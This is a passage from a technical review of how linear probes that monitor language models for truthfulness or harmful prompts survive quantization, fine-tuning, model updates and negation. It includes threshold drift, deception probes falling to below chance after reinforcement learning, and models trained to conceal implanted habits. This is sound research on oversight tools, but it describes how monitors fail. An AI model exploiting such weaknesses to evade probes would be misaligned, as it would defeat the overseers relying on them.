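We found no tests of frozen mass-mean, TTPD or CCS probes under rounding noise, quantization or pruning, but the logistic-regression results give some idea of what to expect. In the simple model described earlier, independent errors reduce a mass-mean probe's separation by no larger a share than a logistic-regression probe's. If such errors barely change the logistic-regression probe's ranking, they should also barely change the rankings from the mass-mean probe and TTPD's truth direction. Correlated errors could make the mass-mean probe lose a larger share than the logistic-regression probe.

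Individual verdicts depend on how many statements lie near the threshold as well as on the noise. In the earlier example with two activations, the covariance-corrected probe separates the classes more than twice as well as the mass-mean probe, so fewer statements lie near its threshold. Suppose the noise in each activation has a standard deviation one-tenth as large as the activation's own:

| Noise | Changed verdicts, corrected probe | Changed verdicts, mass-mean probe |
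|---|---|---|
| independent in the two activations | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| correlated in the same way as the activations | 1.6% | 2.8% |

Khatri's noise was more like the noise in the second row, at least along the directions with the most variance. A mass-mean probe might therefore change more verdicts than a logistic-regression probe on the same model, even if neither probe's ranking changed much.

A frozen CCS probe should also keep working after mild compression, especially if it compares both halves of each pair, because any error the halves share cancels out. Retraining the probe is riskier because the new run could end up with a different direction by chance, as Schouten and Bloem found on some datasets, or fail to find truth at all, as CCS did on the pruned model. After 8-bit or 4-bit quantization, it is therefore probably safer to keep the old CCS probe than to train a new one, and to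 check it on a few statements known to be true or false.

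## Does a probe survive fine-tuning or a new model release?

A frozen probe usually still ranks inputs well after a developer fine-tunes the model it was trained on or releases a successor trained from that model. Its threshold is less reliable, and the update can multiply false positives. Most of the evidence comes from logistic-regression probes that detect harmful requests. Results from the few tests of truth probes range from almost no loss of performance to a large loss.

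### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to predict text, and applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. These were the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's R1 model.

The probes separated unsafe prompts from safe ones in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which both classes contain alarming words. For example, it includes "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Each probe used the average activation over the last eight tokens, and each test used types of prompt absent from the training data. The table gives AUROC for the frozen probe and for a new probe trained on the successor, along with the angle between the old and new mean-difference directions.

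| Base model | Probe on base | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: new | Angle | Chat: frozen | Chat: new | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

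The frozen probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts. These figures are imprecise because there were only 450 training prompts. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes losses as large as 0.045.

A new probe trained on the successor model beat the frozen one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. This gap is a better measure of what an overseer loses by not retraining than the change in the frozen probe's score, because most of the successors were easier to classify than their base models. A frozen probe can score higher on the successor than on the base model and still miss some of the information the successor contains.

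### How a direction can rotate while the probe keeps working

A probe can keep most of its separation between classes after a 35-degree turn because it measures only how far activations move along its own weight vector. Suppose the difference between the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts in a base model is (2, 0), and the probe's weight vector is (1, 0). If fine-tuning turns the difference by 30 degrees without changing its length, it becomes (1.73, 1). The probe still measures 1.73 of the original 2 units, or cos 30° = 87%. If the activations vary equally in every direction, the spread of the scores doesn't change, so the separation between the classes falls by 13%.

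AUROC falls by less than that. For two normal distributions of scores with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where *d* is the separation in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of 2.09. Reducing it by 13% gives 1.81, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90.

A rotation can even leave the probe's performance unchanged. If fine-tuning keeps the original 2 units in place and adds 1.15 units in the second direction, the new difference, (2, 1.15), is also 30 degrees from the old one, but the frozen probe separates the classes exactly as well as before. A new probe that also used the added component would separate them 15% better.

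Tsatsos's results look like a mixture of these two cases. On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that new probes achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. The evidence for this gap is weak because it comes from only four model families, and the chat models showed no consistent gap. Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction and the directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by similar angles.

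The angle between the average differences predicts the losses of a logistic-regression probe even less reliably, because that probe doesn't point along the average difference. In the earlier two-activation example, a small turn of the same size could weaken or improve the covariance-corrected probe, depending on the direction of the turn. Tsatsos used logistic regression, so the small losses suggest that these updates did not turn the class difference far in a harmful direction.

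### How much does the probe owe to wording?

A probe that recognised only alarming words would keep working after almost any update, because the words stay the same and every version of the model has to represent them. Tsatsos tested how much wording alone could explain by training a classifier on short sequences of characters from the prompts, without using a language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the base-model probes, which scored 0.878 to 0.931.

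The probes' lead was smaller on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, with a lead of only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts at their default threshold but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they seem to respond partly to how dangerous a request sounds. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts at the same default setting.

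The results for harm probes may not carry over to truth probes. A harm probe may rely on alarming language, but a truth probe gets little help from wording, since "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" sound equally ordinary. These experiments can't rule out that fine-tuning preserves the representation of alarming language better than that of factual accuracy, in which case harm probes would survive updates that truth probes do not.

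### Why false positives rise when the ranking stays the same

The extra flags on the distilled models are an example of a threshold problem that Shire and Kim measured directly. They trained harm probes on the average activation over a prompt's tokens, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze the probes and thresholds. They then ran 18 tests on 16 public updates, choosing the best layer in advance using only the old model. The table shows a selection of these tests. The false-positive column gives the rate after the update divided by the rate before, averaged over many random splits of the prompts.

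| Update | False positives, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
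| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference tuning | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false positive rate rose most after the Mistral base-to-chat update, from 1.01% to 15.12%. Wherever false positives at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, because scores rose for both harmful and harmless prompts. The later Mistral release almost eliminated false positives but halved the share of harmful prompts the probe caught. AUROC barely changed in any of the tests, so it barely reflected these shifts.

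A fairly small shift in scores is enough to raise the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1.01% to 15.12%. If their scores are normally distributed with the same spread before and after the update, the threshold goes from 2.32 standard deviations above their mean to 1.03, a shift of 1.29. For harmful prompts, the share flagged rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, which by the same calculation is a shift of 1.07 of their own standard deviations. Both classes' scores rose by similar amounts, so the ranking of harmful prompts relative to harmless ones barely changed.

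The next table applies this calculation to other shifts. A shift increases false positives by a larger factor when the threshold is strict, because a strict threshold lies further into the tail of the distribution.

| Shift in harmless scores | False positives, from 1% | False positives, from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 standard deviation | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| +1.0 | 9.2% | 25.9% |
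| +1.3 | 15.2% | 36.5% |

Real updates changed the spread of the scores as well as shifting them. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 and the harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raising the mean to 0.6 gives 4.2% false positives, raising the standard deviation to 1.2 gives 2.6%, and doing both gives 7.5%. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the observed rates by shifting and rescaling the old scores. In 63 tests with preregistered predictions, this came within a factor of 1.5 of the observed change 90% of the time, compared with 73% for shifting alone. In their earlier tests, among cases where the rate had clearly moved, the figures were 86% and 27%.

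In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. They argue that a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but follow a different distribution. A probe that reads those features could therefore rank statements in the same order even if its scores shift.

### Which updates move the threshold most?

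False positives at least doubled in eight of Shire and Kim's first nine tests, most of which went from a base model to a chat model. False positives doubled in two of the other nine tests and fell by more than half in one. Most of these nine started from models that had already received some post-training. The two sets of tests also used different prompt formats, so the difference in results may not be due to the kind of update.

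*The base case*, an anonymous 2026 paper that Shire and Kim describe, reports similar results. It tested safety probes across checkpoints of two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for 5% false positives. The probes' rankings held up but the thresholds drifted, and updates to an already post-trained model moved the thresholds less than updates to a base model. The paper's full title recommends training safety probes on the base model as the best protection against later changes. That advice applies more to the ranking than to the threshold, because a threshold set on the base model would still have to hold through the large change from base to chat model.

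To compare training data more directly, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the false-positive rate missed its target by a typical factor of 1.6 across layers. After 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the factor was about 10. For every dataset, the error was largest at 25 steps and smaller after further training. Each dataset had only one training run, so another random seed might give somewhat different figures.

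Fine-tuning moved these models' activations mostly in directions the probe does not measure. At layer 12, safety training shifted the average harmless activation by 51, measured in standard deviations of the individual activations. The cosine between that shift and the probe direction was 0.041, so the average moved about 2.1 along the probe. Alpaca fine-tuning shifted the activations by 29, with a cosine of −0.001, so they moved less than 0.05 along the probe. Overall similarity between two models' activations is therefore a poor test of whether a threshold still works.

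Changing the hardware had far less effect than fine-tuning. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer they tested.

### Re-setting the threshold

The simplest fix is to score stored harmless prompts with the updated model and choose a new threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the new threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The Mistral probe then caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update, because a new threshold cannot restore lost separation between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts.

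The stored prompts must resemble the traffic the probe will run on. *The base case* found that resetting the threshold on harmless prompts from a different population did not bring the false-positive rate to its target.

For a truth probe, the equivalent of harmless prompts is a stored set of statements known to be false. The sets in common use are too small for strict thresholds. One has 354 statements, of which 177 are false, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one error. To control how often a probe accepts falsehoods, an overseer would need many more false statements, covering the kinds of statement the probe will encounter.

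An overseer can also check whether the threshold needs attention without collecting new labels. Shire and Kim calculated the mean and standard deviation of the stored scores for harmless inputs before and after each update, then used normal distributions to estimate both false-positive rates. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on falls in AUROC flagged 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

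Two other label-free repairs were less reliable. One, Duan's realignment, maps new activations back to the old ones. It preserved AUROC, but when Shire and Kim fitted the map by regularised regression, the false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine initial tests. The threshold therefore needs checking after realignment too.

The other repair recomputes the means and standard deviations used to standardise the activations. It worked fairly well on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts, but on a sample with only 1% harmful prompts, it left the false positive rate at 5 to 24 times its target. The original mean lay about halfway between the two classes. When nearly all the new prompts are harmless, subtracting their mean moves harmless activations to that halfway point and raises their scores. The same would happen to a truth probe trained on equal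 numbers of true and false statements and then standardised on mostly false text.

### Anchored probes and independently trained models

A developer could give a probe inputs that change less when the model is updated, instead of repairing the probe afterward. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) replaces each activation vector with its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors, so a probe with 300 anchors receives 300 angles. The "global" version joins the activations from several layers into one vector before measuring the angles, while the "local" version uses one layer.

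The probes were trained on XSTest using the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models were then either compressed or fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the resulting changes in AUROC. The ordinary and local results are averages over probes at six layers, and the global probe combines those six layers.

| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Local anchored | Global anchored |
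|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 8-bit (INT8) | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| 3B, 4-bit (NF4) | −0.036 | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| 3B, refusal training | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| 7B, 8-bit (INT8) | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| 7B, 4-bit (NF4) | −0.002 | −0.004 | +0.001 |
| 7B, refusal training | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The global probes lost much less than the ordinary ones, perhaps mostly because they combine layers rather than because they are anchored. Local anchored probes did worse than ordinary probes after refusal training on the 7B model. Most of the quantization damage in the 3B model was in a single layer, and a probe that reads six layers depends less on any one of them. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers together would separate the effect of anchoring from that of combining layers, but the comparison doesn't include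 one.

Anchors also let a probe transfer between independently trained models. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict which option in a multiple-choice question was correct. Ordinary probes transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations. Averaged over six models, anchored probes from other models reached an AUROC of 0.959 on two-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 0.962 for anchored probes trained on the same model. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they reached 0.725, compared with 0.891.

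The probe uses the model's activations from just before it answers, so it may detect the option the model is about to choose rather than the correct one. Transfer was worse to models that answered fewer questions correctly, as we would expect if the probe detects the model's choice. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although a probe trained on that model could still identify the right answers. A truth probe would be most useful to an overseer in such cases, where the model's answer is wrong but its activations still contain information about the right one.

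### Truth probes on fine-tuned models

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, applied frozen truth probes to models whose beliefs they had tried to change with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents describing an alternative reality. In their main experiments, the documents described AI models with particular habits, such as promoting themselves, and mentioned companies and other things that don't exist.

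The researchers added this training to chat models in two ways. In direct training, they fine-tuned the chat model on the documents. In grafting, they fine-tuned the base model on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. They later trained both versions to conceal the habit.

Linear probes were fitted to unrelated factual statements in the unmodified chat model, then used to separate statements about real people, companies and products from statements about fictional ones. The table gives average AUROC over four habits.

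| Model | Unmodified | Direct | Direct, then concealment | Grafted | Grafted, then concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The fall from 0.84 to 0.65 is far larger than any in the studies of public releases, but the same training barely affected the probe in the larger Llama model. Further training can also reverse part of a fall, as the concealment stage did on Qwen, where it raised AUROC by 0.08 to 0.10. The amount of training since the probe was fitted therefore doesn't determine how badly the probe will do.

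Some of the loss may reflect a change in what Qwen represents as true. After direct training, the probability of being real implied by the model's answers rose from 3% to 53% for Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter. When the probe scores Harry Potter as real, it may therefore be correctly detecting what the model represents as true, as with the implanted facts in *Believe It or Not*.

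But the probes' scores changed differently from the model's answers. In a related measurement on Qwen, the probe's average probability of being real fell from 76% to 60% for real things and rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. The model's answers changed mainly by treating made-up things as more credible. These results are consistent with altered beliefs, a damaged probe or both. Refitting the probe on the same unrelated facts would help to separate these explanations. If the new probe also scored Harry Potter as real, the model's representation of him would probably have changed.

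Other fine-tuning has done less damage to truth probes. *Social Priors* applied a TTPD direction unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models, and its AUROC stayed at or above 0.94. That study tested simple statements about cities and translations, whereas the synthetic documents made the models more likely to accept fictional entities as real. A truth probe may therefore stay accurate on most facts but fail on those that fine-tuning has changed.

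These AUROC figures don't show whether a truth probe's threshold moved. Evidence from harm probes suggests it could have moved a long way, even in the models where AUROC stayed near 1.

### Why Duan's probes lost more

Duan found big drops in nearly half of the fine-tuning tests, while Tsatsos and Shire and Kim found almost no loss in AUROC. The studies differ in several ways.

| Study | What the probe detects | Layer | Update | Change in AUROC |
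|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | harm, high stakes, private data, refusals | six layers, pooled | LoRA on chat models | median −0.037 |
| Bakker and Louizos | unsafe prompts | six layers, averaged | refusal training on chat models | −0.048 to −0.098 |
| Tsatsos | unsafe prompts | best in training data | distillation and instruction tuning | −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shire and Kim | harmful prompts | best on the old model | public releases and post-training steps | −0.006 to +0.005 |

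Choosing the best layer explains part of the difference. When Shire and Kim tested other layers, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. But even the worst layer lost less than 0.05 in eight of ten tests, so their probes still held up better than many of Duan's.

The monitored property also matters, since Duan's privacy probes accounted for almost half of the big drops. But the property can't be the whole explanation, because Bakker and Louizos and Tsatsos both used XSTest and got very different results. Their updates also differed, since refusal training directly changes how a model handles unsafe prompts, while distillation mostly teaches it to reason. The models in the first study were also smaller on average.

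Token position is another likely cause. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, where a chat model is about to begin its answer and where training on refusals could have the most effect. Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and Shire and Kim over the whole prompt, which should dilute a change confined to the last token. When Shire and Kim read only the last token instead, AUROC for the OLMo-2 update from the base model to supervised fine-tuning fell by 0.048, whereas it had risen by 0.003 with averaging. That test also used a newly selected layer and regularisation strength, so it doesn't prove that position caused the difference.

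Stronger regularisation reduced the largest loss, as the two-activation example predicted. Shire and Kim regularised their main probes strongly, and the largest loss at any layer was 0.106. With the weaker default setting in the scikit-learn software library, it was 0.157. A stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the mass-mean direction, so this is indirect evidence that mass-mean probes may lose less under fine-tuning. Tsatsos used the weaker default and still found small losses, which suggests that the kind of update matters more than regularisation.

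These differences may not fully explain why Duan's losses were larger. Across Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs, including those on safety data, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.009, and they say they cannot explain the discrepancy with Duan's results.

Reinforcement learning has produced the most inconsistent results. In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as their base models, and probe AUROC changed by at most 0.002. By contrast, *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a blog post about work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task cut deception probes' AUROC outside that task from 0.991 to 0.376, well below chance.

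### What is known about mass-mean and CCS

The best direct evidence on frozen mass-mean probes again concerns harm. Tsatsos applied each base model's mass-mean direction to both successors at every layer, and AUROC fell by at most 0.030. It fell by at most 0.019 for logistic regression, but that method was tested at only one layer per model family, so the results don't show that either method is more robust.

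Du and colleagues found similar mass-mean directions for truth before and after post-training. Adding the base model's truth direction to a post-trained model's activations still changed that model's true-or-false judgements. The refusal direction changed much more during post-training, and adding the base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect on the post-trained model. These results give some reason to expect a truth probe to survive post-training better than a refusal probe, at least for simple facts.

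Another experiment by Du and colleagues is less encouraging. They copied activations for true statements from one model into the other while it judged a false statement. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Reusing a base model's frozen probe resembles the second case, because the probe was trained on the earlier model's activations and is applied to the later model's. However, the probe needs only one direction to stay in place, while the base model's remaining layers may depend on many.

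No one has yet tested a frozen CCS probe across a model update. When the probe has both halves of a contrast pair, it should avoid much of the threshold problem, because a shift common to both halves cancels. Scaling both scores by the same factor also would not change which one is higher.

This protection does not stop an update from weakening the truth signal itself. If the update shifts the two halves differently, someone would have to recompute their means on a new batch with a similar balance of correct answers. In Shire and Kim's tests, restandardisation failed badly when that balance changed. CCS would be most useful on questions that overseers can't answer, where they could not check the balance directly.

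## Which methods survive negation and rewording?

A probe can fail on reworded statements even when the model hasn't changed, if it learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training statements but doesn't in the new ones. Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail this way on negated ones, and adding negated statements to the training set prevents most of these failures. Misspellings, odd word order and translation are harder to handle because they weaken the truth signal even for a probe trained on the altered text.

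### How a "not" can reverse a probe

In the TTPD model, negation reverses the effect of truth along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P but not along the general direction t_G. A statement's position along t_P is high for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and low for both "Hanoi is in Poland" and "Hanoi is not in Poland", so it shows whether the city is in the country, regardless of negation. In affirmative statements, the city is in the country exactly when the statement is true. A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore can't separate the two properties, and it uses both.

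A probe that measured the probability of the text would fail in a similar way. In LLaMA-2-70B, false negated statements tend to be more probable than true ones. The correlation between truth and log probability is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish words.

The size of the failure depends on the lengths of the two directions. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two vectors is

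(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²,

which is negative when t_P is the longer one. Let *r* be the length of t_P divided by the length of t_G. If the two directions are at right angles and the activations vary equally in every direction, the probe keeps (1 − *r*²)/(1 + *r*²) of its separation when it moves from affirmative to negated statements. The table shows the resulting AUROC for an invented probe that separates affirmative statements by four standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of almost 1.

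| *r* | Affirmative-only probe, on negated statements | Probe along t_G, on either kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.14 on negated statements means that it usually scores false ones above true ones. Reversing its scores on these statements would raise the AUROC to 0.86, but someone would first have to identify them. A probe along t_G avoids this problem but is slightly less accurate on affirmative statements, because it doesn't use t_P, which also helps separate true from false there.

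The same problem could arise with a feature other than negation. Commenting on a summary of the TTPD paper, Kretschmar asked whether t_G might be a mixture of features, including one that reverses in French text. Training only on English statements would not reveal such a feature, just as training only on affirmative statements does not reveal t_P. Bürger replied that *Truth is Universal* can't rule this out, but noted that the direction still worked on new topics, new types of statement, and sentences ending in an exclamation mark, although every training statement ended in a full stop.

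### TTPD against the older methods

Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that truth classifiers may fail on negated statements. The hardest test of TTPD in *Truth is Universal* used 52 realistic scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, given some preliminary context, wrote lies itself. Trained only on simple statements, TTPD classified 95 ± 2% correctly, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS. Bürger's later conference slides for the paper list 93.8 ± 1.5% for TTPD.

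These results made TTPD the strongest of the methods in 2024, but they don't isolate the effect of negation. The scenarios also differ from the training statements in length, subject and style, any of which could have hurt the other two methods. CCS varied so much between runs that one run could do about as well as logistic regression and another not much better than chance.

Fu and colleagues trained all four methods on both affirmative and negated statements, so their comparison, described earlier, is more informative about mass-mean. Before pruning, TTPD scored only 3 points higher than mass-mean and logistic regression. Most of the protection against negation therefore seems to come from the training set, which any supervised method can use.

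### Capable models need less help

Bao and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes were logistic regression, mass-mean, a support vector machine (a linear probe that maximizes the margin between the classes), and a small neural network. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

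| Model | Successful topics, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four probes performed almost equally well. As models improve, t_P seems to become shorter relative to t_G, until even a probe trained only on affirmative statements works. The 70-billion-parameter models ran with 8-bit weights to save memory, so the probes' similar performance doesn't depend on full precision.

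The test is lenient, however, because an AUROC above 0.5 requires only that *r* be below 1. A probe with an AUROC of almost 1 on affirmative statements and 0.73 on negated ones would count as a success, though an overseer would notice the difference. The training and test statements also covered the same facts, so a success shows only that the probe can handle a "not" in a familiar topic.

Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their experiments for two reasons. They expected it to have no advantage in capable models, where the affirmative and general directions are nearly the same. They also found that its scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, were distributed much like those of a mass-mean probe. This similarity is expected when the training data is balanced, because the two methods then find the same truth direction.

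TTPD's advantage can return when the model is pruned. After Fu and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TTPD's lead over mass-mean grew to 11 points. The polarity labels that TTPD needs may therefore be worth collecting for weak or heavily compressed models, and less so for large uncompressed ones.

### "And" and "or"

Bao and colleagues trained the same four probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on compound statements, each made of two affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe ranked true compounds above false ones more often than not. The probes did clearly better on "and" than on "or" for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. As with negation, they did better on more capable models.

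Burns and colleagues propose using compound sentences to find out which end of a CCS direction means "true". This works only if compound and simple sentences share a truth direction. The results with supervised probes suggest that they often do, and that "and" would be the safer word to use.

CCS itself does much worse on compound sentences. *CCS on compound sentences* built conjunctions from answers to TruthfulQA questions and read the activations of Llama 2 70B. Logistic regression trained on conjunctions classified them with 97.4% accuracy, so the activations clearly contained the information, but CCS trained on conjunctions reached only 61.7 ± 7.1%. Accuracy rose to 74.8 ± 5.5% when CCS was trained on single answers and then applied to conjunctions. A conjunction has more yes-or-no properties than a simple statement, such as whether its first half is true, and CCS may find one of those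 instead of truth.

### How PA-CCS scores consistency

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a CCS probe treats a statement and its opposite in compatible ways. PA-CCS measures this with four probabilities for each pair of opposed statements. Let *p*₊ and *p*₋ be the probabilities for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and let *h*₊ and *h*₋ be those for the harmful statement. Agreeing with the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so *p*₊ should be close to *h*₋, and *p*₋ close to *h*₊. Polar Consistency measures the departure from this:

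PC = ½[(*p*₊ − *h*₋)² + (*p*₋ − *h*₊)²] × sign(*p*₊ − *h*₊) × sign(*h*₋ − *p*₋).

The sign function is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If the probe scores the safe statement higher when "Yes" follows but the harmful one higher when "No" does, the two signs differ and PC is negative. The formula above follows the version Sadiekh and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their preprint misprints the last term as *h*₋ − *h*₋, which is always zero, so the preprint's formula gives a PC of 0 for every pair.

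The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = *p*₊*h*₊ + *p*₋*h*₋.

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89. Both differences in the PC formula are 0.03 in size, so PC is ½(0.0009 + 0.0009) = 0.0009, or about 0.001. Both signs are positive. CI is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.101 + 0.071, or about 0.17.

The first four rows below are simulated cases from Sadiekh and colleagues. The fifth applies the formulas to a useless probe that gives every input 0.5.

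| Case | *p*₊ | *p*₋ | *h*₊ | *h*₋ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear polarity | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Useless probe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

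The best value of PC is near 0, but the useless probe scores exactly 0. The probe with no clear polarity has the lowest CI in the table, lower than the good probe's. Neither measure distinguishes a probe that favours the safe statements from one that favours the harmful ones. Averages can also mislead, because a PC of −0.2 on one pair and +0.2 on another average to 0. Sadiekh and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and recommend reading PC and CI alongside accuracy.

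### What PA-CCS found

Sadiekh and colleagues used three datasets. The "mixed" set has 622 pairs, including direct negations and contrasting views. The "not" set has 625 pairs that are meant to differ only by negation. The word "not" appears in 52.8% of its harmful statements and 47.5% of its safe ones, so a probe that labeled statements with "not" harmful and the rest safe would be right only 53% of the time. The third set replaces each "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

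The "not" set is less strictly controlled than this suggests. One pair contrasts "Men should not show vulnerability" with "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". A probe could separate these by tone, without using the negation.

The experiments covered 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. Each result is an average over ten CCS training runs for a given model, layer and dataset. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, rephrasing made little difference. Average PC differed by 0.030 and CI by 0.073 between the "mixed" and "not" sets, whereas replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. This is good evidence that the probes responded to the meaning of "not", at least in models where CCS worked to begin with, since the comparison included only models that reached an accuracy of 62.5% in some group of layers.

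Other placeholders, including "moo", "432" and a row of slashes, also lowered accuracy wherever it had been at least 62.5%. The slashes disturbed PC and CI the most. One fine-tuned DeBERTa model, an older type that processes text in both directions, gave similar patterns whether the statements contained "not" or "ttt". This stability doesn't establish robustness, because a probe that is insensitive to negation would be just as stable.

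Size made a large difference:

| Models | Layers with accuracy of at least 62.5% | Layers with accuracy of at least 75% |
|---|---|---|
| under 2 billion parameters | 19% | 1.6% |
| 2 billion parameters or more | 52.4% | 28% |

Even in the larger models, CCS had an accuracy below 62.5% in almost half the layers. In the layers where its accuracy was at least 75%, the median PC was 0.055 and the median CI was 0.410. A perfectly symmetrical probe would have a CI of 0.41 if it gave the preferred answers a probability of about 0.71 and the others 0.29. These scores are much less decisive than the 0.92 and 0.08 in the worked example, and nearer to those of the useless probe.

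Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy, lower CI and a PC closer to 0 than base models, and their results varied less. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model's internal beliefs more coherent. Some of the gain may instead come from including Llama Guard among the tuned models, since Meta trained it specifically to recognise harmful content.

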